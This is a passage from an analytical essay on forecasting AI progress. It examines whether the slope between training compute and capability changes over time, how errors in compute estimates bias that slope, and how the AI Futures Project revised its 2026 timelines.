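Naam's other finding bears on the slope. Between June and October 2026, the length of real task that OpenAI's models could handle at 80% success grew much more slowly than the METR trend predicts, so the gap between the two widened. Those four months fall within the period in which METR saw rapid acceleration at Anthropic, but research work at OpenAI showed no such acceleration. However, four months is a short period, the data come from a different company, and researchers may hand over harder tasks as their models improve, which would hold the success rate down. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic because it has not released comparable figures, which he calls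 irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. Monthly success rates on real tasks at Anthropic, going back to before October 2025, would test the acceleration more directly than another point on AECI.

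## Whether the slope between compute and capability changes over time

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up. If that is right, either Anthropic's algorithms improved faster or each tenfold increase in compute raised capability more than before. Forecasters need to know which, because better algorithms help even a company that stops adding compute, while a steeper compute slope helps most when compute keeps growing.

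### A moving intercept and a moving slope

A regression can allow for both:

*C* = *b*ₜ + *k*ₜ · (log *F* − 25) + error

As before, *C* is capability, *F* training compute and *k* the scaling slope, while *t* is the model's release date. Subtracting 25 makes the intercept *b* the expected score of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. A rising intercept means that the same compute buys more at every scale. A rising slope means that extra compute itself buys more. With invented scores:

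| Training compute | At first | Intercept rises by 5 | Slope rises from 10 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 130 | 135 | 125 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 140 | 145 | 140 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 150 | 155 | 155 |

The largest model scores 155 in both cases, so only the smaller ones show what happened.

The intercept *b* depends on the choice of 10^25 FLOP as the reference point. Without the subtraction, *b* would be the expected score of a model trained with a single operation. The steeper slope in the last column would then lower *b* by 125 points, even though a model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores the same as before. If the intercept falls while the slope rises, it may therefore be only because the line has become steeper.

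In the time-varying version, the intercept drifts upwards and the slope follows a random walk:

*b*ₜ = *b*ₜ₋₁ + *a* + *u*ₜ

*k*ₜ = *k*ₜ₋₁ + *w*ₜ

The constant *a* is the average algorithmic progress per year, and *u* and *w* are random shocks. The slope is constant if the variance of *w* is zero, which the on-off indicators described earlier can test.

The Kalman filter estimates both the intercept and the slope, and a model's compute determines how much an unexpected score changes each estimate. Suppose the two estimates each have a variance of 4, with uncorrelated errors, and the noise variance is also 4. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP scores 4 points more than predicted, the filter raises both estimates by 1.3, since a higher intercept or a steeper slope could explain the score. Suppose a model of the same age, trained with only 10^23 FLOP, also scores 4 points more than originally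 predicted. After both scores, the intercept estimate is 2.6 above its original value and the slope estimate is 0.2 below.

### Why frontier models cannot separate the two

Epoch AI's figures for the frontier are 14 ECI points a year and 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute a year. Many combinations of slope and algorithmic progress add up to 14:

| Scaling slope (points per tenfold increase) | Contribution of compute (points a year) | Algorithmic progress (points a year) |
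|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 15 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 14 | 0 |

If compute grows by exactly 0.7 a year, log *F* is a constant plus 0.7*t*. Putting this into the regression with a fixed slope gives

*C* = constant + (0.7*k* + *a*) · *t*

The data determine only the sum in brackets, and adding more frontier models would not change that. An opposite change in algorithmic progress can also hide a change in the slope.

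If compute growth halved, we could tell different slopes apart, because the frontier would rise by 10.5 points a year with a slope of 10 and by 8.75 points a year with a slope of 15.

Frontier data provide information about the slope only through models' deviations from the compute trend. This information is poor because a company that trains an unusually large model may also have unusually good algorithms, and a model may seem unusually large only because the estimate of its compute is wrong.

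### What smaller and older models add

A model released today with the same compute as the frontier models of two years ago has 1.4 orders of magnitude less than today's leaders. It should be 14 points behind them if the slope is 10 points per order of magnitude, and 21 points behind if the slope is 15. Either gap is easy to measure. Model families are even better for estimating the slope, because their members share a training recipe and a release date and differ mainly in size.

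Ho and colleagues used three such families from Meta and also tried two regressions on all models with known or estimated compute. The slopes below are converted to ECI points.

| Models | Scaling slope (points per tenfold increase) | Yearly fall in compute needed for a given capability |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (February 2023) | 9.9 | 5-fold |
| LLaMA 2 (July 2023) | 11.0 | 4-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 (July 2024) | 6.6 | 20-fold |
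| All models, ignoring release date | 12.1 | 2.7-fold |
| All models, with release date in the regression | about 7 | 20-fold |

A lower slope always implies faster algorithmic progress, because any capability gains that compute doesn't account for are attributed to algorithms. The average slope of the three families, 9.2, gives a central estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold per year.

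The two regressions on all models probably err in opposite directions. Newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so a regression that ignores dates attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute. Including the date removes that bias but makes errors in the compute data far more harmful, as a worked example below shows. The family average lies between the two estimates, as expected.

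The slope is 4.4 lower for LLaMA 3.1 than for LLaMA 2, but this is weak evidence that the slope fell within a year. Each slope comes from only four models, and the LLaMA 2 models span just one order of magnitude of compute. If each ECI score has an error of 2 points, the two slopes have standard errors of roughly 2.6 and 1.6, and the drop is about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference. Ho and colleagues could not explain the low LLaMA 3.1 slope and trust it less than the others.

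They also looked for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute. These pairs gave estimates that the compute needed falls between twofold and 400-fold per year, with a median of about tenfold. The estimate from a single pair can be absurd. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If algorithmic progress continued at that monthly rate, the compute needed would fall about 240-million-fold in a year.

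Many small models also learn from the outputs of larger ones (distillation), which can distort estimates of the slope. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* tracks the smallest model from a major developer to score about 15% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The compute needed falls 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. However, Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and training what was left to imitate the original. The 10^21.4 FLOP covers only that imitation training. Training the original took about 10^23.9 FLOP, more than Flan-UL2 needed. If small models increasingly learn from large ones, they will move closer to the frontier, and the scaling slope will seem to fall even if it is constant for models trained from scratch.

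### A test on 809 models

The same study contains the most direct test for a changing slope. It covers 809 non-reasoning models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It regresses the log-odds of a model's MMLU-Pro score on log compute and fixed effects, which are separate constants for each of the study's three periods and for each major developer. Because of these constants, the slope reflects how scores vary with compute among models from the same developer and period. A tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%.

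Between the first and last periods, the intercept rose by as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have raised scores, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, since the midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart. The intercept was 0.70 higher in the second period than in the first, and 0.69 higher in the third than in the first. Shared progress at a given level of compute thus seems to have stopped around the start of 2024, although the standard errors of 0.18 and 0.13 are large enough to allow for some further improvement.

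To test for a changing slope, the researchers multiplied log compute by the period indicators, which gives each period its own slope:

| Period | Scaling slope (log-odds per tenfold increase) | Difference from first period | Standard error of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to September 2023 | 0.64 | | |
| October 2023 to June 2024 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| July 2024 to March 2025 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

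Both differences are positive, but neither is close to statistical significance. The study concludes that there is no evidence of a meaningful shift. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the slope is stable, because the 95% interval for the last difference runs from −0.22 to 0.54. The slope may have fallen by a third or risen by more than four-fifths.

The test could reliably detect only a very large change. If the slope had risen by 25%, a test with this standard error would find a significant difference about 13% of the time. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the slope rose by about 84%. On the ECI, a 25% rise from a slope of 9.2 would add 1.6 points a year at the current growth rate of compute, enough to matter for a forecast.

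The slope varies more clearly with the amount of compute than with time. Among the major developers' models, it is 1.10 for the half with less compute and 0.47 for the half with more, a difference of more than two standard errors. Returns to compute may diminish at larger scales. Alternatively, errors in the test questions may lower the best models' scores, or the compute figures for large models may be less accurate.

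The choice of slope affects the study's main result, that compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. The log-odds rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. A common slope of 0.79 predicts a rise of 2.9 from compute alone, which implies that GPT-4.5 was inefficient for its size. With the slope of 0.47 for larger models, compute accounts for only 1.7 of the 2.5.

### Predicting the next generation from compute

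Another way to test stability is to fit the relationship on one period and check whether it holds in the next. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this for thousands of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve to estimate the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute should not exceed. They then checked how many models from the following months stayed below the curve.

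On four of the benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the share of models that did not beat the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That is a loose standard, because at 96% twice as many models would beat the curve as intended, and at 100% none would. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the curve missed its target by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. On a stricter measure, which also counts how far scores are from the curve, its error was 21% smaller than the flat line's.

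On difficult competition mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the old curve, so the same compute yielded higher scores than before. Zhang and colleagues' result for MMLU-Pro is consistent with the study of 809 models, in which the period constants were flat after early 2024, though both draw on the same public leaderboard. Together, the two studies suggest that in 2024 the intercept rose for mathematics and hardly moved for general knowledge. Neither provides much evidence about frontier reasoning models.

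### A common slope for time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues' forecasts require a constant slope between log compute and log time horizon. If compute and time horizon have both grown at constant rates and compute also sets the pace of algorithmic progress, as they assume, then a given percentage increase in compute must always have raised the time horizon by the same percentage.

If horizon growth sped up in 2024 while compute kept growing at the same rate, then either the slope rose or algorithmic progress stopped tracking compute. Evidence for a speed-up is also evidence against their model.

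A check of the constant slope used two model families from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Most of the horizons were estimated from benchmark scores rather than measured directly. The fit gave each combination of family and benchmark its own constant and used one slope for all 30 data points. This slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after the constants (R² = 0.906), but the horizons of the largest models levelled off.

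One possible reason is that the smaller Llama models used their compute less efficiently. Meta trained all sizes on the same text, about 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), which is more than a small model needs. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have achieved the same training loss (prediction error). They calculated this minimum with the Chinchilla formula, which predicts loss from the number of parameters and the amount of text. With the formula's published constants, the 8-billion-parameter model could have matched its loss with half the compute, while the 70-billion model was close to optimal. The adjustment widens the compute gap between the two models from 0.94 to 1.23 orders of magnitude, which makes the early part of the line less steep and the levelling off less marked. The shared R² rises to 0.949.

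A high R² over four orders of magnitude doesn't show that the slope is constant, because a straight line would also fit a gentle curve well. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed the slope to decline with compute, R² rose to 0.972, which accounts for almost half of the variance that the constant slope left unexplained. With a declining slope, a slowdown in compute growth would delay week-long time horizons by seven years instead of two.

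With their adjusted slope, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8, or 1.5 doublings. At 5 ECI points per doubling, that is about 7.5 points, not far from the 9.2 of Ho and colleagues. The similar slopes of the two families show that different recipes can have the same slope, but the families came out about two months apart, which is too close together to show whether the slope stays the same over time. The implied rate of algorithmic progress is 3.5-fold a year, with an interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

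### When a steeper slope looks like steady progress

The estimates of algorithmic progress above assume that better algorithms raise the intercept. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the historical gain came from a steeper slope instead. An earlier estimate put the total improvement in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. But when Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small modern model and retrained it, they could account for less than a tenfold gain.

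Their explanation is that some improvements help more at larger scales. They trained Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the older design, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Improvements made to Transformers since 2017 did not noticeably change the slope, and the choice of optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, made no difference to it.

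The other scale-dependent change was the Chinchilla correction of 2022, when researchers realised that they had been making models too large for the amount of training text. All the improvements together give a 3,360-fold gain when extrapolated to the compute of 2023. The switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction for a factor of 3.7, together 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

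A one-off change in slope can look like years of steady algorithmic progress. Suppose a new design raises the slope from 8 to 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the two designs are equally good at 10^22 FLOP. Developers switch at that point, then increase compute by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year without changing their algorithms further. The new design's lead over the old one grows by 1.4 points a year. An analyst who keeps the slope at 8 would report this as algorithmic progress, but it would end as soon as compute stopped growing. An analyst who used the new design as the reference would report no progress. Gundlach and colleagues stress that measured algorithmic progress depends on the reference algorithm.

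The largest networks behind the 88% figure had only 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023, so the figure relies on a long extrapolation. It also concerns how well models predict text, not how they score on benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues' data allow a crude check on more recent models. If new methods steepen the slope, capability at a fixed amount of compute should rise fastest at the largest scales. The median gain is 0.3 of their units a year for models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, 0.5 for 10^24 to 10^25, and 0.4 above that. These gains show no clear pattern, but each estimate comes from three to ten models.

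*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post whose author disclaims expertise, uses Gundlach and colleagues' results to argue that core training algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. It tests this claim on nanochat, a small model that matches 2019's GPT-2 at about 1/600 of the cost. The post roughly attributes this reduction to factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better training text, only some of which are algorithmic progress in the usual sense.

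The post also warns of double counting. Adding chips can reduce efficiency because larger numbers of chips are harder to coordinate. If a company recovers that efficiency through better engineering, it may record the recovery as algorithmic progress. An analyst who has already counted the extra chips at full efficiency would then count the same gain twice.

### How errors in compute distort the slope

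Leading companies no longer publish the compute used to train their models, so analysts have to estimate it. The study of 809 models estimates compute as 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For several closed models, it takes those numbers from a website's guesses. Compute still dominates the study's results when those models are excluded.

Published compute figures can also be wrong. The study puts DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches a calculation using all 671 billion of the model's parameters and its 14.8 trillion training tokens. But DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token, so the figure should be about 18 times lower, or 10^24.5 FLOP.

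Random errors in compute bias the slope towards zero. Let *x* be a model's true log compute and *z* = *x* + *v* the estimate, where the error *v* is unrelated to anything else. A regression of capability on *z* gives

estimated slope = *k* · Var(*x*) / (Var(*x*) + Var(*v*))

Error in the compute figures widens their spread but not that of the scores, so the same gain in capability seems to need more compute. Random errors in the scores make the estimated slope less precise without biasing it.

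Errors in the compute estimates bias the slope more when the regression also includes the release date. Suppose models are released evenly over three and a half years while the trend in log10 compute rises by 0.7 a year. True log compute scatters around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.3, a factor of 2, and the estimates have errors of the same size. True log compute then has a variance of 0.59 and the errors a variance of 0.09, so without the date in the regression, the errors shrink the estimated slope by 13%. Including the date removes the trend, which leaves true log compute with a variance of 0.09, the same as the errors, so the estimated slope is half the true one. If the true slope is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute and algorithmic progress adds 7 points a year, the regression gives a slope of 5 and progress of 10.5 points a year.

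Growing errors in the compute figures can also make a constant slope appear to fall. In the same example, suppose the figures are typically wrong by a factor of 1.4 in the early years and 2.8 in the later ones, as companies disclose less. A regression that includes dates would estimate a slope of 8 for the early models and 3 for the later ones, even though the true slope is 10 throughout. A time-varying regression that treats the compute figures as exact would therefore wrongly show a sharp fall in the returns to compute.

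If an analyst guesses a closed model's compute partly from how capable it is, the errors push the slope up instead. Guesses that stay close to the average bias the slope less than noisy measurements do. An analyst could give each compute figure its own error variance, as one can for ECI scores, and check how much the slope changes under different assumptions.

### Compute that the regression leaves out

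Compute estimates often cover only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out the compute that reasoning models use for reinforcement learning and inference. DeepSeek's R1 shares its pre-training with DeepSeek-V3 but scores 6.6 ECI points higher. In a regression on pre-training compute with a slope of 9.2 points per tenfold increase, this gap would appear as an algorithmic improvement equivalent to 5.2 times as much compute, although some of the gap came from additional compute.

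Uncounted reinforcement learning compute affects the estimates differently depending on which companies used it. If all companies expanded reinforcement learning at the same rate, its effect would look like algorithmic progress. If the companies with the largest pre-training runs also used the most compute for reinforcement learning, the slope could appear steeper after 2024 even if each kind of compute had the same effect as before. For this reason, the study of 809 models left out ten reasoning models, including o1. Its test for a changing slope therefore doesn't cover the shift to reasoning models, which is the change most likely to have affected the slope.

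A better regression would have separate slopes for pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference compute. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, but evaluators can vary inference compute themselves. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares how older and newer models improve as their token budget grows. On most benchmarks, newer models do better at the largest budget tested, and on every benchmark their success tends to start rising at a smaller budget. Whether newer models also gain more from each further tenfold increase in tokens depends on the benchmark. For inference compute too, the evidence that newer models get more from a given amount is much stronger than the evidence that the slope has changed.

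### Different benchmarks, different slopes

A single scaling slope also assumes that compute helps about equally with all kinds of tasks. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks, using parameter count in place of compute. In the raw scores, the slope depends heavily on the benchmark, the type of model and who submitted it. It typically differs from the average slope by almost as much as the average itself, so it is near zero in some settings and nearly double the average in others. Benchmarks account for about 30% of this variation.

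Hardy and colleagues then separated a general ability, common to all six benchmarks, from skills specific to each. General ability rises strongly with model size, and its slope is stable across contributors. Of the specific skills, only the one for MMLU-Pro rises much with size, about half as steeply as general ability. Those for mathematics, scientific reasoning and following instructions hardly change. This is a reason to estimate the slope on a broad index such as the ECI instead of on single tests.

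The slope of a broad index still depends on its mix of benchmarks. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points on knowledge tests and 8 on mathematics. An index that weights the two equally has a slope of 10, and if mathematics gradually replaces the knowledge tests, the slope falls to 8. Algorithmic progress would also seem to speed up, because mathematics is where Zhang and colleagues found that scores kept rising at the same level of compute. Keeping the benchmarks fixed would avoid this, but the best models would soon answer nearly every question correctly.

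## Variation around the trend and its effect on forecasts

A forecast needs a margin of error as well as a slope. The margin depends on how much new scores usually differ from the trend and how much the slope can change before the forecast date.

### When volatility itself drifts

The simplest unobserved components models use one fixed variance for each kind of shock. A stochastic volatility model lets the logarithm of the variance follow its own random walk:

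ln *V*ₜ = ln *V*ₜ₋₁ + ηₜ

Here *V* is the variance of the noise, the level shocks or the slope shocks, and η is a random step that averages zero. The logarithm keeps *V* positive and makes each step multiply *V* by a factor. A step of 0.7 doubles the variance and makes the typical shock 41% larger.

Drifting volatility makes extreme surprises more common. Suppose ln *V* has moved by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 since an analyst last estimated it. The chance of a shock more than three times the old typical size is then 3.5%, compared with 0.3% if volatility is constant. Nearly all of the extra risk comes from cases where volatility has risen without the analyst knowing.

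### Three sources of scatter

Scores can scatter around a trend because of measurement error, because companies deliver progress in uneven jumps, or because the underlying pace changes. Each cause produces a different correlation between neighbouring steps, where a step is the change from one record to the next minus trend growth. If an error makes one score too high, the step up to it is too large and the next step is too small, so independent errors give a correlation of −0.5. Jumps of random size that permanently raise the level give a correlation of zero. A changing pace gives a positive correlation, because large steps tend to follow large steps.

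Among the thirteen reasoning-model records in Epoch AI's table, the correlation is −0.56, with a standard error of roughly 0.3. The scatter therefore looks mostly like measurement error, or luck in individual models that doesn't carry over to their successors. Twelve steps are too few to rule out a contribution from the other two sources.

The published intervals also suggest that measurement error alone could account for all of the scatter in these records. They imply a typical error of 1.5 ECI points, while the records' standard deviation around their trend line is only 1.2.

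Oddly, the scatter is smaller than the error, and the gap is larger for the older models. The nine non-reasoning records after GPT-4 have typical errors of about 2.2 points but scatter around a straight line by only 0.5. Independent errors would almost never produce so little scatter. This is partly because a record has to beat the previous one, which excludes unlucky scores. But most of the error is probably shared, moving neighbouring scores up or down together. Shared error doesn't show up as scatter, so a forecaster who judges the uncertainty from the scatter alone will miss it.

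The frontier rises only when a model sets a record, so it falls relative to the trend line between records. A chart of records doesn't show this variation because it has points only on the days when records were set. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no model in Epoch's table had beaten it by 13 August. The trend line had reached 164.5 by then, which put the frontier 2 points below trend after nine weeks without a record.

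The size of this effect depends on how often new records are set. With growth of 14 points a year and a record every seven weeks, a 1.9-point gap opens before each new record, and the wait between records makes the frontier on a random day vary by about half a point. With eleven months between records, as after GPT-4, the same growth would open 13-point gaps, and the variation would be 3.7 points. More frequent releases can therefore make the frontier steadier even if research is no steadier.

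### Has the frontier become steadier?

Scatter in the ECI records can be compared in several ways, and the results conflict. The table shows the residual standard deviation, in ECI points, around a separate line fitted to each group's Epoch AI scores.

| Comparison | Earlier group | Later group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 non-reasoning and 13 reasoning records | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| The same without GPT-4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
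| 5 records before September 2024 and 13 after | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The same without GPT-4 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The top row suggests that progress has become steadier, but the difference is not significant at the 5% level. The earlier variance is 3.1 times the later one, and a standard test would require a ratio of 3.7. The distances from the earlier line also follow a pattern. GPT-4 is 3.2 points above it, Claude 3 Opus is 2.7 below, and later models climb steadily to 2.1 above. A straight line fits these models badly, so much of the apparent volatility comes from a bend in the trend.

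Excluding GPT-4 reverses the conclusion. The later variance is then 6.3 times the earlier one, a statistically significant increase in volatility. Because the direction of the change depends on one model from 2023, this result is no basis for widening or narrowing a forecast.

Splitting the records by date is more relevant to forecasting, and it shows no change in scatter. But one side has only five records, so the 95% interval is wide, and the typical scatter before September 2024 could have been anywhere from half to four times what it was afterwards. Reliably detecting a doubling in scatter would take about 18 records on each side of the break, or two and a half years of records at the recent frequency. Detecting a 50% increase would take about 50 on each side.

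Measurement has also become less precise at the top of the scale. The 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for o1 and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, so the error variance has grown about fivefold. One likely reason is that the index fixes GPT-5 at 150, so uncertainty about the size of a point has more effect on scores further from 150. In a stochastic volatility model that doesn't account for the intervals, this larger error could look like more erratic progress.

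### Benchmarks that miss together

A model that scores above the trend on one benchmark usually does so on others too. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examined 19 language models with scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. It fitted a straight line through time to each benchmark, with slopes ranging from 9 percentage points a year for general knowledge to 34 for competition maths. It then subtracted the trend from each model's scores and correlated the remainders across benchmarks.

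After he removed the trends, all ten pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.71. The first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation, explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. These are nearly the same finding, because with five equally correlated benchmarks the first component explains (1 + 4*r*)/5 of the variance, which is 77% when *r* is 0.71. It would explain 20% if the benchmarks were uncorrelated.

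The simplest explanation for these correlations is that some models are better than others released around the same time. If a company releases a large and a small model on the same day, the large one may be above the line on all five benchmarks and the small one below it on all five, so the benchmarks are correlated even though nothing has changed over time. The correlations aren't evidence of a cycle that lifts and lowers all capabilities together, because the calculation ignores the order of the models. Each correlation compares the same model's results on two benchmarks, so shuffling the 19 sets of residuals would leave the 0.71 unchanged but would remove any cycle.

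To look for a cycle, one would average each model's five residuals and check whether models released at about the same time tend to fall on the same side of zero. Even this test could mislead, because benchmark scores flatten as they approach 100%, and a straight line fitted to a curved series leaves a run of scores on one side and then a run on the other, even without a cycle.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) repeated the exercise with 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) and twelve benchmarks from a leaderboard captured in July 2026. Adjusting for release date lowered the main factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. The interval for that drop, −5.3 to 32.7 points, includes zero, so even this larger sample doesn't establish that release date explains part of the factor's large share. The results do support Krakauer's finding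 that most of the common variation remains after the adjustment.

Forecasts for different benchmarks therefore tend to be wrong together. If forecast errors are as strongly correlated as Krakauer's residuals, five correct forecasts provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones. Averaging over five benchmarks would reduce the typical error by only 12%, and averaging over any number of benchmarks would reduce it by at most 16%.

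### How a moving slope widens a forecast

With a fixed slope, an error in the estimated growth rate widens the forecast in proportion to its distance. A moving slope widens it faster because early shocks have the most time to act, as they do in a long gap between scores. A shock that arrives *s* years from now moves the level *H* years ahead by *H* − *s* times its own size. If slope shocks build up a variance of *W* per year, then

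variance from slope shocks = ∫₀ᴴ *W*(*H* − *s*)² d*s* = *W* · *H*³/3

Suppose slope shocks change the growth rate with a standard deviation of 4 points a year over one year. This standard deviation grows with the square root of time, so it is 8 points a year over four years. The shocks then add a standard deviation of 4 · √(*H*³/3) points to a forecast *H* years ahead, which is 2.3 points at one year and 12 points at three. Tripling the horizon multiplies the added variance by 27 and the added standard deviation by 5.2.

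The table compares the standard deviations, in ECI points, of complete forecasts of the next record, counted from June 2026. The calculations treat the scatter of 1.2 points as independent noise and assume a new record every seven or eight weeks.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed slope | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Moving slope | 4.3 | 9.1 | 15.0 |
| Fixed slope with occasional future breaks | 2.8 | 6.9 | 12.3 |

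The moving slope adds more uncertainty to the forecast than its shocks alone would, because it also makes the current growth rate harder to estimate. The standard error of the current slope is 0.6 points a year if the slope never changes, since all thirteen records help to estimate it, but about 2.7 if the slope keeps moving, since only the latest records then help much.

The last row assumes that the slope suddenly changes by 8 points a year, up or down, at random times, once every four years on average. Eight points is the difference between Epoch's two growth rates. These breaks add the same variance as the slope shocks, since 8² divided by 4 is 4², but the forecast errors are distributed differently. The chance of no break, which would leave the old line accurate, is 78% over one year and 47% over three. If a break comes halfway through a three-year forecast, the forecast misses by 12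 points. A normal distribution with the same variance would overstate the typical error and understate the chance of a very large one.

The forecast is less uncertain if the slope tends to return to a long-run rate. If half of any departure from that rate disappears within a year, slope shocks with the same variance add 6.3 points of uncertainty after three years instead of 12.

Epoch AI's forecast assumes a fixed slope and places the trend at just under 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166.2 to 176.4 for a record set that day. An interval calculated from the central scores alone would be about half as wide. Epoch's is wider because it refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the index, which accounts for shared measurement errors that don't show up in the scatter around the line. Slope shocks of the size in the example would add only 1 point of standard deviation over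 the seven months between the last fitted record and that date. Measurement error is therefore the main source of uncertainty in a forecast for the next few months, while possible changes in slope matter more over the next few years.

### How earlier forecasts fared

In the most relevant backtest, by Ho and colleagues, the trend line as of September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They deliberately chose the least favourable starting date, just as reasoning models appeared, and every model that later set a record in their data was a reasoning model. A small miss under those conditions would support using straight-line forecasts.

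The size of the forecast error depends heavily on the data. On Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, a line through the five records from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicts a frontier of 131 for August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150, so the line missed by 19 points. Its 90% margin, based on the scatter of the records around it, was about 5 points. Without GPT-4, the line is steeper and predicts 143, which misses by 7 points, but its margin is less than 2 points because the four remaining records are almost perfectly aligned. The backtest is stronger evidence against the margins than against the slopes. A fixed-slope model fitted to a short, smooth stretch of data produces narrow margins because it assumes that future data will be equally smooth.

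Forecasters who used more than a trend line also underestimated the latest change. thezvi writes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Forecasts have also overestimated progress. Naam found slow growth in real research tasks at OpenAI, which fell far short of the growth in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which AI systems soon take over AI research. This error and the earlier underestimate involve different companies and measures, so one doesn't offset the other. Forecasts can underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate progress in practical work in the same year.

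### AI Futures' revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its forecasts in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the median forecast of one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them.

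The largest change came less than three months later, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's central estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up and calculate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up if it causes 80% of the increase. Even the group's most aggressive forecast from August had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

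Their main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point where a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this a 50% chance before 2029. In November, all of them thought it likely to happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

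The post uses several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| What the method extends or assumes | Resulting date |
|---|---|
| Recent improvement in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing effect of each ECI point on the speed of software research | July or December 2027 |
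| Productivity gains reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, given a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods don't assume that automation will speed up progress any further. The research-taste method gives 2027 even if the recent pace merely continues, so the group's conclusion depends on the faster rate lasting, but not on runaway feedback. The methods also share a good deal of evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if the five dates were independent.

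The researchers got the February date by running their existing model many times and keeping only the runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May gives later dates, because runs that match both figures tend to grow more slowly than those that match only the November figure.

Filtering the model on a speed-up of 1.7 treats that value as certain, although METR would not be surprised by a true overall factor of 1.3. This uncertainty matters because the model gave a speed-up of 1.7 only a 4% probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the 4% is right, and that METR would report a speed-up of this size 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The report would then raise the probability to only 25%. Lifland and colleagues instead conclude that their model was wrong and list possible reasons, though they call that analysis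 highly preliminary. Their conclusion is reasonable if other evidence had already cast doubt on the 4%, but then it is odd to forecast with a filtered version of the same model.

The moving-slope example has a similar problem. Suppose Anthropic's growth rose from 15 to 29 points a year over about a year. If slope shocks have a standard deviation of 4 points a year per square-root year, that rise would be a shock of 3.5 standard deviations, which has a chance of about 1 in 2,000. If ln *V* could have drifted by about 1 beforehand, the chance would be about 1 in 50. A forecaster who accepts METR's estimate should therefore expect more large changes in slope, and these could be slowdowns.

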